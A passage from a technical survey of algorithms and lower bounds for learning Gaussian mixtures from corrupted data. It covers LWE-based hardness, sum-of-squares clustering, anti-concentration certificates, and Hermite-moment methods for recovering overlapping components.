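| LWE takes more than 2^(ℓ^δ) time, even for a success rate only 2^(−ℓ^δ) better than guessing | polynomial in d | about (log d)^(1/2 + 1/(2δ)) |
| LWE takes more than 2^(ℓ^δ) time for a success rate noticeably better than guessing | polynomial in log d | about (log d)^(1/(2δ)) |

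As δ approaches 1, the last two entries approach log d and √(log d). The difference comes from the number of samples. When the number of samples is polynomial in d, the most extreme lie about √(log d) standard deviations from the center along the hidden direction, so the mixture has to include slabs that far out. When the number is only polynomial in log d, the slabs don't need to extend nearly as far.

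These reductions still hold as of December 2026. In August, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) presented an algorithm meant to solve LWE, but Bernstein (2026) reported a computer-checked proof by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry that it needs at least 2^(n/9) operations for problem size n. The quasi-polynomial quantum attack that Anthropic published in November works on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. The reductions above use unstructured lattices. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers called CIRG, Anthropic found no better attack on those, quantum or classical. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October doesn't contradict the assumed 2^(ℓ^δ) hardness either. That hypothesis concerns the time needed to decide whether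 a logical formula can be satisfied, and neither reduction assumes it. CIRG mentions classical attacks that use the refutation, but they apply to structured lattices and are only slightly subexponential. Even on unstructured LWE, an attack that takes, say, 2^(ℓ/log ℓ) steps would be slower than 2^(ℓ^δ) for every δ below 1 once ℓ is large. The new algorithm for formulas is also far from practical, since Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

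### What remains possible for small k

The cryptographic results apply when the number of components, k, grows with d. For a fixed k, d^k is polynomial in d, so these results don't show that the exponent must increase with k. Only the theorems about restricted families support that conclusion.

Evenly spaced slabs can't close this gap. Bruna and colleagues give a simple algorithm for their problem that computes a covariance matrix from enough samples to detect the tiny deviation from Gaussian variance. For k slabs, it takes roughly 2^(O(k²)) time, which is polynomial in d when k is about √(log d). The strongest reduction of Gupte and colleagues stops at that same value of k.

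Gupte and colleagues consider three possibilities for smaller k. The first is that a different mixture is hard for every growing k, and that this can be proved using lattices. The second is that such a mixture is hard for reasons unrelated to lattices. The third is that the SQ bound does not hold for algorithms in general, and the true complexity of learning a k-GMM is closer to a fixed polynomial in d times 2^(k²). At d = 10,000 and k = 5, the factor 2^(k²) is about 34 million, while d^k is 10^20.

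The natural candidate for the first two possibilities is the original construction, with slabs at the roots of a Hermite polynomial. Its exactly matching moments make the covariance test fail for k ≥ 2, and it has no even spacing to exploit. Gupte and colleagues leave open whether this construction can be proved hard for all algorithms under a lattice or other cryptographic assumption.

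## Separating distinct clusters despite outliers (2018 to 2020)

The lower bounds for parallel pancakes apply to components that barely overlap, so distinct clusters can still be hard for fast algorithms. But distinct clusters let an algorithm sort the samples by cluster first and then estimate each component with the 2016 methods for a single Gaussian. The sorting has to work even though outliers may form a false cluster or fill the gap between two real ones.

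### Round clusters

Suppose k components have equal weights and variance 1 in every direction, and their means are at least Δ apart. The simplest method joins the samples that are closest together. In 10,000 dimensions, the squared distance between two samples from the same component averages 20,000, with a standard deviation of 283. For samples from components whose means are 10 apart, the average is only 100 higher, which is too small a difference to distinguish from random variation. In d dimensions, this method needs Δ² to exceed about √d, so Δ has to exceed about d^(1/4).

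Vempala and Wang improved this to about k^(1/4) by first projecting the data onto the k-dimensional subspace that contains the means. Hopkins and Li (2017) describe their result in *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs* as the first progress on the problem in more than 15 years. For any γ > 0, their algorithm handles a gap of k^γ with k^O(1) · d^O(1/γ) samples and (dk)^O(1/γ²) time, and recovers every mean to within an inverse polynomial in k.

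With 10,000 components, k^(1/4) is 10 and k^(1/8) is 3.2. The smaller gap takes much longer to handle, because the exponent of the running time is of order 64 at γ = 1/8. A gap of a constant times √(log k), where √(log k) is about 3 here, requires d^O(log k) samples and d^O(log² k) time. For gaps of smaller order than √(log k), any method needs more than polynomially many samples in the worst case.

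Two other groups reached similar separations at the same time, and all three results appeared in print in 2018. Kothari, Steinhardt and Steurer also used sum-of-squares (SoS) programs, in work that includes the preprint *Better Agnostic Clustering Via Relaxed Tensor Norms* (2017). Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017), built on methods for data in which most points are outliers. These methods apply to mixtures because samples from the other components can be treated as outliers when estimating any one component. For any fixed γ, all three approaches run in polynomial time when the gap is of order k^γ. *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time* (2021) later reduced the gap to nearly √(log k), still in polynomial time.

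### A cluster as the solution of equations

Hopkins and Li look for n/k of the n points whose moments resemble those of a single component. Each point X_i gets an unknown w_i, which is 1 if the point is selected and 0 otherwise. The constraints are:

- w_i² = w_i for every i, which forces each w_i to be 0 or 1;
- w_1 + … + w_n = n/k;
- in every direction, the t-th moment of the selected points about their own mean is at most some bound M, where t is a fixed even number.

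Each true cluster satisfies these constraints, up to sampling error, if M is slightly above the t-th moment of a standard Gaussian. The algorithm also relies on the converse, that any solution S consists almost entirely of points from one cluster.

Suppose S takes a fraction a of its points from cluster 1 and a fraction b from cluster 2. All three sets have the same size, so the points that S shares with cluster 1 also make up a fraction a of cluster 1. If a set has t-th moment at most M, then any fraction a of its points has an average within (M/a)^(1/t) of the set's mean. The average of the shared points is therefore that close to the mean of S and to the mean of cluster 1, so these two means are at most 2(M/a)^(1/t) apart. The same argument applies to cluster 2. If c is the smaller of a and b, then

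Δ ≤ 4(M/c)^(1/t), and therefore c ≤ M(4/Δ)^t.

At Δ = 20, the smaller share is at most 4% using second moments (M = 1), 0.5% using fourth moments (M = 3), and 0.03% using eighth moments (M = 105). With ten clusters and fourth moments, the nine clusters that contribute least to S together supply less than 5% of it.

Using higher moments thus allows for smaller gaps. At a gap of k^γ, t must be of order 1/γ to bring c well below 1/k. Estimating moments of that degree in d dimensions takes d^O(1/γ) samples, which explains the sample count.

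### From equations to an algorithm

Trying every subset would take exponential time. The SoS method instead solves the same kind of semidefinite program that appeared in the lower bounds, which takes n^O(D) time at degree D. It returns averages of products, called pseudo-averages, that need not come from any real collection of solutions.

Pseudo-averages do satisfy every inequality that can be proved from the constraints by adding and multiplying low-degree polynomials, using otherwise only the fact that squares are nonnegative. For example, w_i = w_i² and 1 − w_i = (1 − w_i)² follow from the first constraint, so the pseudo-average of w_i lies between 0 and 1. Hopkins and Li prove that solutions follow true clusters using only steps of this kind. The argument above relies on standard inequalities between moments, which have such proofs, so the pseudo-average of the product ab is small for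 every pair of clusters.

The algorithm still has to extract the clusters. Suppose six points form two clusters, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The program may return the average of the two correct solutions, in which every w_i is 0.5, so these values don't distinguish the clusters. But the average of w_i·w_j is 0.5 if points i and j belong to the same cluster and 0 if they don't. So the algorithm picks a point i at random and collects every point j for which the pseudo-average of w_i·w_j is large.

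To handle outliers, the program adds two unknowns for each observed point X_i, a replacement X_i′ and a variable z_i that is 0 or 1. The constraint z_i(X_i − X_i′) = 0 forces the replacement to equal the observed point whenever z_i = 1, which must hold for (1 − ε)n points. The moment constraints then apply to the replacements. The clean samples are one valid choice of replacements, so a solution exists, and any solution agrees with the clean samples on all but at most 2εn points.

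These few disagreements do little harm because both sets have bounded higher moments. *Robustly Learning any Clusterable Mixture of Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that if two sets with Gaussian-like moments share all but a fraction ε of their points, the average of any squared low-degree polynomial differs between them by a factor of only 1 ± O(√ε), which doesn't depend on d. Because an adversary can concentrate all the outliers in one cluster, the relevant fraction for k equal clusters is kε.

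Hopkins and Li also give a new result for a single cluster. They estimate its mean to within order ε^(1−1/t), using d^O(t) samples for fixed ε, when its first O(t) moments have SoS-provable bounds. At ε = 0.01, this error is 0.1 for t = 2 and 0.03 for t = 4, ignoring constants. Their result doesn't require Gaussian data or a known covariance, unlike the filter's sharper bound for Gaussians.

### Three ways to be nearly disjoint

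Two papers from May 2020 extended robust clustering to components of any shape, one by Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues and the other by Bakshi and Kothari (2020, *Outlier-Robust Clustering of Non-Spherical Mixtures*). Neither result had been known even for k = 2. Both papers use the fact that two Gaussians can be nearly disjoint only if they differ strongly in their means, in their variance along some direction, or in their covariances as a whole.

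The means of neighboring slabs in the three-pancake mixture are 1.72 apart, which is 17 standard deviations along the hidden direction. An algorithm for round clusters misses this separation because it compares the gap with the largest standard deviation in any direction, which is 1.

Suppose two Gaussians have the same center and differ only in one direction, where their standard deviations are 1 and 0.001. A sample within 0.004 of the center in that direction almost certainly comes from the narrower one, and the TV distance between the two is 0.997. The distance becomes exactly 1 if the narrower Gaussian has zero variance in that direction. It is also 1 in subspace clustering, where each group of data lies in its own lower-dimensional subspace, however close together the subspaces are.

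Two covariances can also differ slightly in every direction. Suppose that in 10,000 dimensions, one Gaussian has variance 1 in every direction and the other has variance 1.2. Along any line, their TV distance is only about 0.04. But a sample's squared length averages 10,000 under the first Gaussian and 12,000 under the second, with standard deviations of 141 and 170, so a threshold near 10,900 separates the two almost perfectly. The Frobenius norm accounts for this difference because it adds up the squared differences over all directions. Relative to the first covariance, the distance here is 0.2 × √10,000 = 20.

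This classification is quantitatively weak. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that if two components have overlap δ (1 minus their TV distance), and neither their means nor their covariances as a whole are far enough apart, then their variances in some direction differ by a factor of at least (log 1/δ)^(1/6). To guarantee a factor of 10, log(1/δ) must be a million. "Nearly disjoint" in these theorems therefore means far less overlap than clustering would need in practice.

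### Certifiable anti-concentration

The program for round clusters fails on clusters of arbitrary shape because it relies on a variance bound of 1 for every component. Without that bound, it can compare a subset's higher moments only with the subset's own variance, and two clusters together can pass this test. If half the points are close to −L and half close to L, the variance is about L² and the fourth moment about L⁴, so the ratio of the fourth moment to the squared variance is about 1, well below the Gaussian value of 3. Diakonikolas and colleagues calculate that two distant groups with a 21–79 split match the value of 3 exactly.

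Such a pair differs from a Gaussian because many of its points lie in a narrow interval. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has probability at most about 0.8δ of falling within δσ of any given value, a property called anti-concentration. In the example with standard deviations 1 and 0.001, a subset with half its points from each component has a standard deviation of about 0.7 along the special direction, and at least half its points lie within 0.004 of the center. A Gaussian with the same standard deviation would have only 0.45% of its points there.

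To bound the share of the subset's points near the center, an SoS program uses a polynomial that is nonnegative everywhere, about 1 near the center, and small on average under a Gaussian. The polynomial's average over the subset gives this bound. The program can't count the points in an interval directly because interval membership isn't a polynomial.

The best degree-4 polynomial for bounding the share of points at exactly 0 is (1 − x²/3)². It equals 1 at 0, and its average under a standard Gaussian is 1 − 2/3 + 3/9 = 2/3, so the first four moments imply only that at most 2/3 of the points lie at 0. No argument from the first five moments can give a smaller bound, because the three-point distribution behind the pancakes matches all five and has exactly 2/3 of its weight at 0.

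Using more moments improves the bound only slowly. For odd K, the K-point quadrature rule matches 2K − 1 moments and puts a weight of about 1.25/√K at 0, so proving that less than 10% of the points lie at 0 takes more than 300 moments. In general, proving that the fraction is less than δ takes on the order of 1/δ² moments, and the polynomials in both papers have this degree up to logarithmic factors.

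Diakonikolas and colleagues construct their polynomial by approximating a narrow tent-shaped function around 0 on an interval of length about 1/δ. The polynomial grows rapidly outside that interval, but Gaussian tails are thin enough to keep its average small. The tent's width is about δ, or roughly δ² of the interval's length, and resolving details that fine requires a polynomial of degree of order 1/δ².

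The number of samples needed depends on the degree of the moments used. In a mixture of k parallel pancakes, at least one thin slab has weight 1/k or more, so an algorithm that could certify that no thin slab holds this much could detect the pancakes. In the worst case, this takes moments of degree at least 2k, for which the known methods need about d^k samples. The 2020 papers use polynomials of higher degree, so their sample counts are d^poly(k), where poly(k) is a fixed power of k.

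The certificates require this many samples even for mixtures that don't resemble the hard case. *Dimension Reduction via Sum-of-Squares and Improved Clustering Algorithms for Non-Spherical Mixtures* (Anderson, Bafna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of k equally weighted Gaussians with mean 0, each flat along a different direction and round otherwise. The 2020 methods need at least d^Ω(k) samples for this mixture, but Anderson and colleagues cluster it and some other special kinds of mixture with fewer samples by avoiding the certificates.

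Separating components whose covariances differ in Frobenius norm doesn't require anti-concentration, because a quadratic polynomial is enough to detect a subset that mixes points from both. In the example with variances 1 and 1.2, suppose a subset takes half its points from each component. The squared lengths of its points have a standard deviation of about 1,010, compared with 156 for a single Gaussian with the same covariance.

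### The guarantees for equal weights

The first version of the paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues had a gap where it turned these arguments into SoS proofs. They multiplied an inequality by a subset's share of a cluster minus a small constant, which reverses the inequality if that difference is negative. An ordinary proof can treat this as a separate case, in which the share is already small and nothing is left to prove. An SoS proof can't split into cases like this, because its polynomial identities must hold for all values of the unknowns at once.

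Diakonikolas and colleagues noticed the problem after reading Bakshi and Kothari's manuscript. The repaired proof starts from an upper bound on the subset's variance along the separating direction. The bound follows because some direction divides the components into two groups whose difference is large compared with the spread of the whole mixture. The algorithm separates these groups and then repeats the procedure on each. Bakshi and Kothari's running time initially depended on the largest ratio between two components' variances in any direction. They later removed this dependence, but the new version misclassifies more points.

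Diakonikolas and colleagues use the SoS program only for a rough clustering, which misplaces a small constant fraction of the points. They then estimate each component with a robust method for a single Gaussian, reassign every sample to the component under which it is most likely, and estimate again. The program may return several candidate clusterings, so they choose among the results by testing them against the data.

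In the table, η is an accuracy the user chooses, F and f are functions for which the papers give no practical values, and õrder ε means order ε up to logarithmic factors.

| Result | Separation between components | Samples | Running time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and Li (round, clean data) | means k^γ apart | k^O(1) · d^O(1/γ) | (dk)^O(1/γ²) | means within 1/poly(k) |
| Bakshi and Kothari (any shape) | overlap at most exp(−poly(k/η)) | n = d^poly(k/η) | n^poly(k/η) | fraction O(k^(2k))(ε + η) of each cluster misplaced |
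| Diakonikolas and colleagues (any shape) | overlap at most f(k) and at most a power of ε | n = d^F(k)/poly(ε) | n^F(k) | õrder ε in TV distance for each component |

For fixed k, the error in the last row is optimal up to logarithmic factors. However, the only bound Diakonikolas and colleagues give for F(k) is a tower of exponentials whose height is polynomial in k, and they did not try to reduce it. The guarantee also requires the corruption to be below f(k).

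Bakshi and Kothari's exponent is much smaller, but their error grows quickly with k. The factor k^(2k) is 16 for two components, 729 for three and almost ten million for five, so with five components the bound is meaningful only if ε is below about one in ten million. No method can do better than misplacing a fraction of order kε. Another version of their algorithm matches this order, up to an added η, but its running time depends on the ratio of variances. Their proofs use only anti-concentration and bounds on the moments of quadratic polynomials, so they also cover some non-Gaussian clusters, such as stretched copies of the uniform distribution on a sphere.

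### The flaw for unequal weights

Both papers prove their clustering results in detail for equal weights. Bakshi and Kothari suggest only that an extension to unequal weights seems possible. Diakonikolas and colleagues state their main theorem for any weights of at least w_min, and sketch a reduction to the equal-weight case in an appendix. The reduction replaces component i with w_i/w_min identical copies, each of weight w_min, and then runs the equal-weight algorithm.

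Liu and Moitra point out that this reduction does not work. The ratio w_i/w_min need not be a whole number. For example, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would require 2⅓ copies of the larger component. Splitting the mixture into ten copies of weight 0.1 would solve this case, but weights of 0.3001 and 0.6999 would take 10,000 copies, and the exponent of d grows with the number of copies. Rounding the weights to multiples of 1/A acts like extra corruption, typically of order 1/A, which is too much when each copy has a weight of only 1/A. Copies of the same Gaussian also overlap completely, which violates the assumption that every pair of components is nearly disjoint.

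Liu and Moitra initially avoided the problem by assuming that all weights are fractions with a bounded denominator. They also restated the clustering theorem so that it separates groups of components and allows components within a group to be close or identical.

Bakshi and colleagues, a team with members from both 2020 papers, then removed the assumption on the weights. Their program searches for a subset of αn points, where α is the smallest weight, instead of a whole cluster. Any large enough cluster contains many such subsets with Gaussian-like moments, so the program needs no copies. A further constraint limits the pseudo-average of each point's selection variable to about α, which prevents the program from concentrating on one cluster.

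The solutions are now pieces of clusters, and the algorithm has to reassemble them. It draws about (1/α)log(k/η) pieces and guesses at random which belong on each side of a split. For k = 3 and η = 0.01, ignoring constants, it draws about 17 pieces if α = 1/3, which gives about 130,000 possible guesses, and 114 pieces if α = 0.05, which gives about 2 × 10^34. The split misplaces at most a fraction η + O(ε/α⁴) of each component, so at α = 0.1 the corrupted fraction ε has to be well below one in ten thousand.

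The repaired algorithm takes d^((k/α)^O(k)) time, so a component with small weight makes it slow even when k is small. Bakshi and colleagues attribute this dependence on α almost entirely to certifiable anti-concentration. Their algorithm for overlapping components avoids the dependence by using a partial clustering step that doesn't need anti-concentration certificates.

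## Overlapping components by generating functions, and near-optimal total error (2020 to 2022)

Clustering can divide a mixture into groups, but the components within a group may overlap so heavily that no procedure could tell which component a sample came from. In November 2020, Liu and Moitra presented an algorithm that recovers such components from corrupted data in polynomial time for any fixed k. It searches for parameters whose Hermite moments match robust estimates from the data. In 2021 they reduced the total error to nearly ε by estimating the mixture as a whole instead of recovering each component.

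### Identifiability without factors of d

Matching moments works only if mixtures with different components have different moments. The proofs for clean data guarantee only a difference that shrinks as d grows, and corruption can hide a difference that small.

Liu and Moitra therefore prove a stronger property that they call robust identifiability. It requires a family of test functions such that, whenever the components of two mixtures differ by α in TV distance, some function's average differs between the mixtures by at least a power of α. The power may depend on k, but the bound must not depend on d. The functions must also have bounded variance, because an adversary can shift the average of a function with variance 1 by about √ε without being detected.

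Earlier proofs for distinct clusters classified the ways two Gaussians can be nearly disjoint. When components overlap, one can't pair off the components of two mixtures and cancel each pair, so Liu and Moitra needed another argument.

### Cancelling one component

Rescale space so that the whole mixture has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and write the covariance of component i as I + S_i, where I is the identity matrix. For a vector u, let a_i = μ_i·u and b_i = uᵀS_iu. If u has length 1, component i projects onto u as a Gaussian with mean a_i and variance 1 + b_i. Let h_m be the mixture's m-th Hermite moment along u. For two components, a single function of an auxiliary variable y stores all these moments:

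F(y) = w_1 exp(a_1y + b_1y²/2) + w_2 exp(a_2y + b_2y²/2) = 1 + h_1y + h_2y²/2 + h_3y³/6 + …

F is the mixture's generating function. Let D_1 be the operator that turns a function f(y) into f′(y) − (a_1 + b_1y)f(y). It turns the first exponential into 0 and the second into

[(a_2 − a_1) + (b_2 − b_1)y] exp(a_2y + b_2y²/2).

The corresponding operator D_2 for the second component differentiates only the polynomial in brackets. Applying it once leaves b_2 − b_1 in front of the exponential, and applying it again leaves 0. Applying D_1 once and D_2 twice therefore reduces F to 0.

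Now take a second mixture as a candidate for the first, and mark everything that belongs to it with a hat. Apply D_1 once, D_2 twice, D̂_1 four times and D̂_2 seven times to F̂. The first three steps put polynomials of degree at most 3 in front of the candidate's two exponentials, so four applications of D̂_1 remove the first exponential. The second then has a polynomial of degree at most 7 in front of it, which seven applications of D̂_2 reduce to a constant. At y = 0 the result is

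5040 · ŵ_2 (b̂_2 − b_1)(b̂_2 − b_2)²(b̂_2 − b̂_1)⁴.

The same steps turn F into 0, so applying them to F̂ − F gives the same result. But the coefficients of F̂ − F are the differences between the two mixtures' Hermite moments. Fourteen steps differentiate at most 14 times, so at y = 0 only the first 14 differences matter:

5040 · ŵ_2 (b̂_2 − b_1)(b̂_2 − b_2)²(b̂_2 − b̂_1)⁴ = P_1(ĥ_1 − h_1) + … + P_14(ĥ_14 − h_14),

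where each P_m is a polynomial in the parameters of both mixtures. If the Hermite moments nearly match, the right side is small, so some factor on the left must be small too. If the candidate's own two covariances are clearly different, Ŝ_2 must be close to S_1 or S_2. Exchanging the two mixtures gives the converse, that each true covariance is close to one of the candidate's.

For k components with distinct covariances, the same construction uses 2^(2k) − 2 Hermite moments, which is 62 for three components and 1,022 for five. This is more than necessary, at least in one dimension, where six moments are enough to identify a mixture of two components.

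The identity holds for every vector u, so both sides are polynomials in the d coordinates of u. Liu and Moitra avoid factors of d by comparing the lengths of these polynomials' coefficient vectors. For b̂_2 − b_2, this length is the Frobenius norm of Ŝ_2 − S_2, up to a constant factor. They also prove that when low-degree polynomials are multiplied, the length of the product's coefficient vector is at least a constant times the product of the factors' lengths. The constant depends on the degree but not on d. If they instead evaluated b̂_2 − b_2 along a single random direction in 1,000 dimensions, its value could be only about a thousandth of the Frobenius norm.

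### From the identity to an algorithm

The identity contains the true parameters, which the learner doesn't know, so Liu and Moitra use it only to analyse a sum-of-squares (SoS) program. The program's unknowns are k perpendicular unit vectors intended to span the means, and another k intended to span the matrices S_i. The algorithm guesses the weights and the coefficients that express each mean and covariance in terms of these vectors, which is 2k² + k numbers in total, or 10 for two components and 55 for five. It tries every combination on a fine grid and solves one program for each. Each guess fixes the distances between the candidate's covariances before the program is solved, so the factor (b̂_2 − b̂_1)⁴ cannot make the left side small.

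The constraints require the candidate's first several Hermite moments to be close to the robust estimates. Since the identity is an equation between polynomials, the program's pseudo-averages must satisfy it too. The polynomials P_m are unknown, but the proof requires only that they exist and have bounded coefficients. Liu and Moitra say that the algorithm comes essentially "for free" once they prove identifiability.

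To extract the covariances, the algorithm computes the pseudo-averages of all products of two entries of Ŝ_i, arranges them in a matrix and takes its k leading eigenvectors. Doing this for every i gives a space of at most k² dimensions that nearly contains all the true S_i, and the algorithm searches a grid in that space. It then fixes the covariances and finds the means with a second program of the same kind. It outputs a list of candidate mixtures, with length polynomial in 1/ε, and at least one candidate is close to the true mixture component by component. Robust identifiability also helps choose among them, because any candidate that is close enough to the true mixture as a distribution must have nearly the right components.

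Two preparations make this work:

- The robust estimates of the Hermite moments have an error of order √ε, with no factor of d, only if the components are not too far apart relative to the spread of the mixture. The algorithm therefore first clusters the data into groups in which a chain of overlapping components connects every pair.
- Some means or covariances may be almost but not exactly equal, which weakens the factors in the identity. The proof considers a series of length scales, each far smaller than the last. There are fewer than k² pairs to compare, so at some scale every pair is either much closer or much farther apart, and the proof treats the close ones as equal.

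The theorem guarantees an error of ε raised to a power that depends on k, and one part of the proof shows how small that power can be. If the estimated Hermite moments have error η, the covariances in the program lie within order η^(1/2^k) of the space spanned by the true covariances, treating weights and separations as constants. With η = √ε and ε = 10^(−8), this bound is roughly 0.1 for two components and 0.75 for five. The exponent halves with each extra component, and later steps of the proof reduce it further. In the known lower bounds, the exponent shrinks only in proportion to 1/k.

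### Assumptions, and a concurrent result

The original theorem made three assumptions:

- Every weight is a fraction with a bounded denominator, which avoids the flaw in the earlier clustering proof for unequal weights.
- Every two components are at least a constant apart in TV distance, however small ε is.
- The variance of every component in every direction lies between a power of ε/d and a power of d/ε.

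The constants could be any functions of k, but the exponents in the running time and the error depend on them. Liu and Moitra later removed the first assumption, although the weights must still exceed a bound that depends on k. They also reduced the required separation to a power of ε. Some separation of this kind is necessary because corruption can hide the difference between components that are even closer. They kept the limits on the variances, explaining that these avoid problems with numerical precision.

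Bakshi and colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time. Both teams begin with clustering. Liu and Moitra then solve an SoS program for the parameters, while Bakshi and colleagues arrange the Hermite moments in a multi-dimensional array, called a tensor, and break it down into simpler terms from which they estimate the components. In the table, every exponent of ε depends on k.

| Result | Assumptions | Output | Error |
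|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Moitra, first version | bounded denominators; components a constant apart; limits on variances | every component and weight | a power of ε |
| Bakshi and colleagues, first version | none, apart from finite precision | a k-GMM close to the whole mixture | a negative power of log(1/ε) |
| Liu and Moitra, revised | weights above a bound that depends on k; components a power of ε apart; limits on variances | every component and weight | a power of ε |
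| Bakshi and colleagues, revised | none, apart from finite precision | a k-GMM, which also matches the components once near-duplicates are merged and very light ones left out | a power of ε |

Bakshi and colleagues' algorithm uses d^O(k) samples, times a factor that depends on ε and k. Liu and Moitra's algorithm uses a number of samples polynomial in d/ε for fixed k, but they don't give the exponent.

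The logarithmic error bound in the second row is very weak. Bakshi and colleagues give the exponent of log(1/ε) as k^(−O(k²)). If the hidden constant is 1, the exponent for two components is 1/16, and the bound at ε = 10^(−6) is 0.85. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require log(1/ε) = 10^16.

Both teams describe the two original results as independent and concurrent, and their accounts of the later work agree. Liu and Moitra reduced the separation requirement in their 2021 paper on total error. Bakshi and colleagues then improved their own error to a power of ε and strengthened one of Liu and Moitra's structural results to add parameter recovery. Liu and Moitra, in turn, used the clustering method that Bakshi and colleagues had repaired to drop the condition on denominators.

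According to Liu and Moitra, every algorithm for robust parameter recovery known in mid-2021 relied on their identifiability theorem. They say that all their assumptions come from the clustering step and that "standard tricks" suffice to reduce the required separation, whereas Bakshi and colleagues say that removing each assumption takes significant new ideas. Liu and Moitra did reduce the separation themselves, which supports their view on that point. But the improvement for small weights came from Bakshi and colleagues, whose clustering made the complexity polynomial in 1/w_min instead of exponential. Liu and Moitra acknowledge that this also lets their own algorithm handle weights as small as a power of ε.

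The combined result is now a standard tool. For example, in their 2024 work on clustering, Anderson and colleagues use the identifiability and recovery theorems from Bakshi and colleagues' paper.

### Measuring a mixture without separating its components

Because of the accuracy floor for overlapping components, no refinement of these methods can recover components to within order ε. The whole distribution can still be estimated that accurately, and in 2021 Liu and Moitra gave a polynomial-time algorithm that nearly does so, published at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in 2022. For fixed k and under conditions on the weights and variances, its TV error is Õ(ε), meaning ε times a power of log(1/ε).

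This approach replaces identifiability with a property called strong observability. A class of distributions has this property if there is a fixed list of test functions such that, for any two distributions in the class, the differences between the functions' averages under the two distributions sum to the TV distance, up to logarithmic factors. Any two distributions have an event whose probabilities under them differ by the full TV distance, but that event depends on the pair, as in the slow tournament between candidates, where each pair has its own region. With a fixed list, the learner can estimate every average once and then look for any distribution that matches.

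Mixtures A and B, which illustrated the accuracy floor, show why this helps. When their means differ by order δ, for small δ, their third Hermite moments and their densities differ only by order δ³. An error of order ε in the moments can therefore cause an error of order ε^(1/3) in the means, but only of order ε in the distribution.

### Why a fixed number of moments is enough

Liu and Moitra prove that Hermite moments up to a degree that depends only on k can serve as the test functions. Their proof uses the same differential operators, this time to find a relation among the Hermite moments of a mixture.

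For a single Gaussian, applying D_1 to the generating function gives 0. Comparing the coefficients of each power of y then shows that

h_(m+1) = a_1h_m + m·b_1h_(m−1).

Each Hermite moment thus follows from the two before it. A mixture satisfies a longer recurrence of the same kind, and so does the difference between two k-GMMs, because it is a combination of 2k exponentials. Removing them all takes 2^(2k) − 1 steps. If the first 2^(2k) − 2 Hermite moments of two mixtures agree, then by the recurrence all later ones agree too. For k = 1, this requires 2 moments, as expected, since the mean and variance determine a Gaussian. For k = 2, it again requires 14.

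The full sequence of Hermite moments determines the distribution. The characteristic function, which is the average of exp(iz·u) over samples z, determines any distribution. Multiplying it by exp(|u|²/2) gives a power series whose coefficients are the Hermite moments, up to known factors.

An algorithm needs bounds on how errors grow through the recurrence and the inversion, not just exact agreement. These bounds hold for mixtures in what Liu and Moitra call regular form, where the means, the matrices S_i, the variances and the inverse variances are all at most a power of log(1/ε).

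Some condition like this is unavoidable, because a distant component with small weight can change a moment greatly while barely changing the distribution. If distances are at most a power of log(1/ε), the distortion is at most a larger power of log(1/ε).

However, these powers are large. Liu and Moitra note that Õ(ε) hides a factor of the form (log(1/ε))^m, where m is the number of Hermite moments the algorithm matches. Even with m = 14, ε(log(1/ε))^14 falls below 1 only when ε is less than about 10^(−24). The result is nearly optimal as ε shrinks to 0, but it guarantees nothing at realistic levels of corruption.

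### Estimating the moments to within order ε

The 2020 algorithm estimates Hermite moments with error of order √ε, because it uses only a bound on their variance. Reducing the error to Õ(ε) requires knowing the covariance of the Hermite polynomials over the clean data, much as the filter for the mean of one Gaussian uses a known variance.

That covariance depends on Hermite moments of up to twice the degree. The recurrence supplies the missing ones, so the algorithm can improve its estimates in rounds:

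1. Estimate the first m Hermite moments with an error of order √ε.
2. Solve for the coefficients of the recurrence that these estimates satisfy, and use it to extend them to degree 2m.
3. Compute the covariance of the Hermite polynomials from the extended list.
4. Estimate the first m Hermite moments again, using this covariance, and return to step 2.

Repeating the cycle reduces the error from order √ε to Õ(ε). At ε = 10^(−6), the error falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

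### Gaussians with polynomial weights

The algorithm still has to find a distribution with the estimated moments. To find a k-GMM, it would have to solve a large system of polynomial equations in the means, covariances and weights. Liu and Moitra see no structure in this system that would make it tractable. Its solutions can also lie far apart, since mixtures as different as A and B both nearly satisfy it.

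The new algorithm avoids the system by starting from rough estimates of the components, each within ε^c of the truth for some c that depends on k. A modified version of the 2020 algorithm produces these estimates and merges any components that are too close to tell apart. The new algorithm then multiplies each rough estimate by a polynomial that corrects it.

In one dimension, suppose the true component has mean t and variance 1, and the rough estimate is a standard Gaussian with density φ. The true density is

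φ(x) · [1 + tx + t²(x² − 1)/2 + …].

If ε = 10^(−6) and t = 0.01, the terms after t² contribute only about 10^(−6), so a polynomial of degree 2 is enough. In general the degree is of order 1/c and doesn't grow with the number of Hermite moments to match. This matters because the observability theorem applies only when the number of moments is much larger than the degree.

Because t is unknown, the learner treats the polynomial's coefficients as the unknowns. The Hermite moments of the output are linear in these coefficients, so the learner solves linear equations instead of a polynomial system.

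This is also why the output is not a k-GMM. Nothing forces the fitted coefficients to equal t and t²/2 for the same t, and requiring it would bring the polynomial equations back. The output has the form

Q_1(x)G_1(x) + … + Q_k(x)G_k(x),

where G_1, …, G_k are the rough Gaussians and Q_1, …, Q_k are polynomials. A fitted polynomial can be negative in places (1 + 0.01x is negative below −100), so a further step adjusts the polynomials until the result is a genuine probability distribution. One can draw samples from it and estimate the probability of any event, but its parts don't correspond to groups in the population.

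The polynomials can be very large. If the rough estimates were accurate to ε^(1/8), the degree would be about 8, and a polynomial of that degree in 100 variables has about 350 billion coefficients.

The correction works only because each rough Gaussian is already close to the component it replaces. Do and Dao show that a polynomial times one fixed Gaussian can be a very poor approximation to a mixture. They take a standard Gaussian and add a component of weight e^(−N/2) at distance √(2N). For N = 20, the weight is below 0.00005 and the distance is 6.3. Leaving the component out would change the mixture by less than 0.00005 in TV distance, but if the mixture's Hermite series is cut off after degree 20, the area between the resulting function and the true density is more than 70. This error grows exponentially with N.

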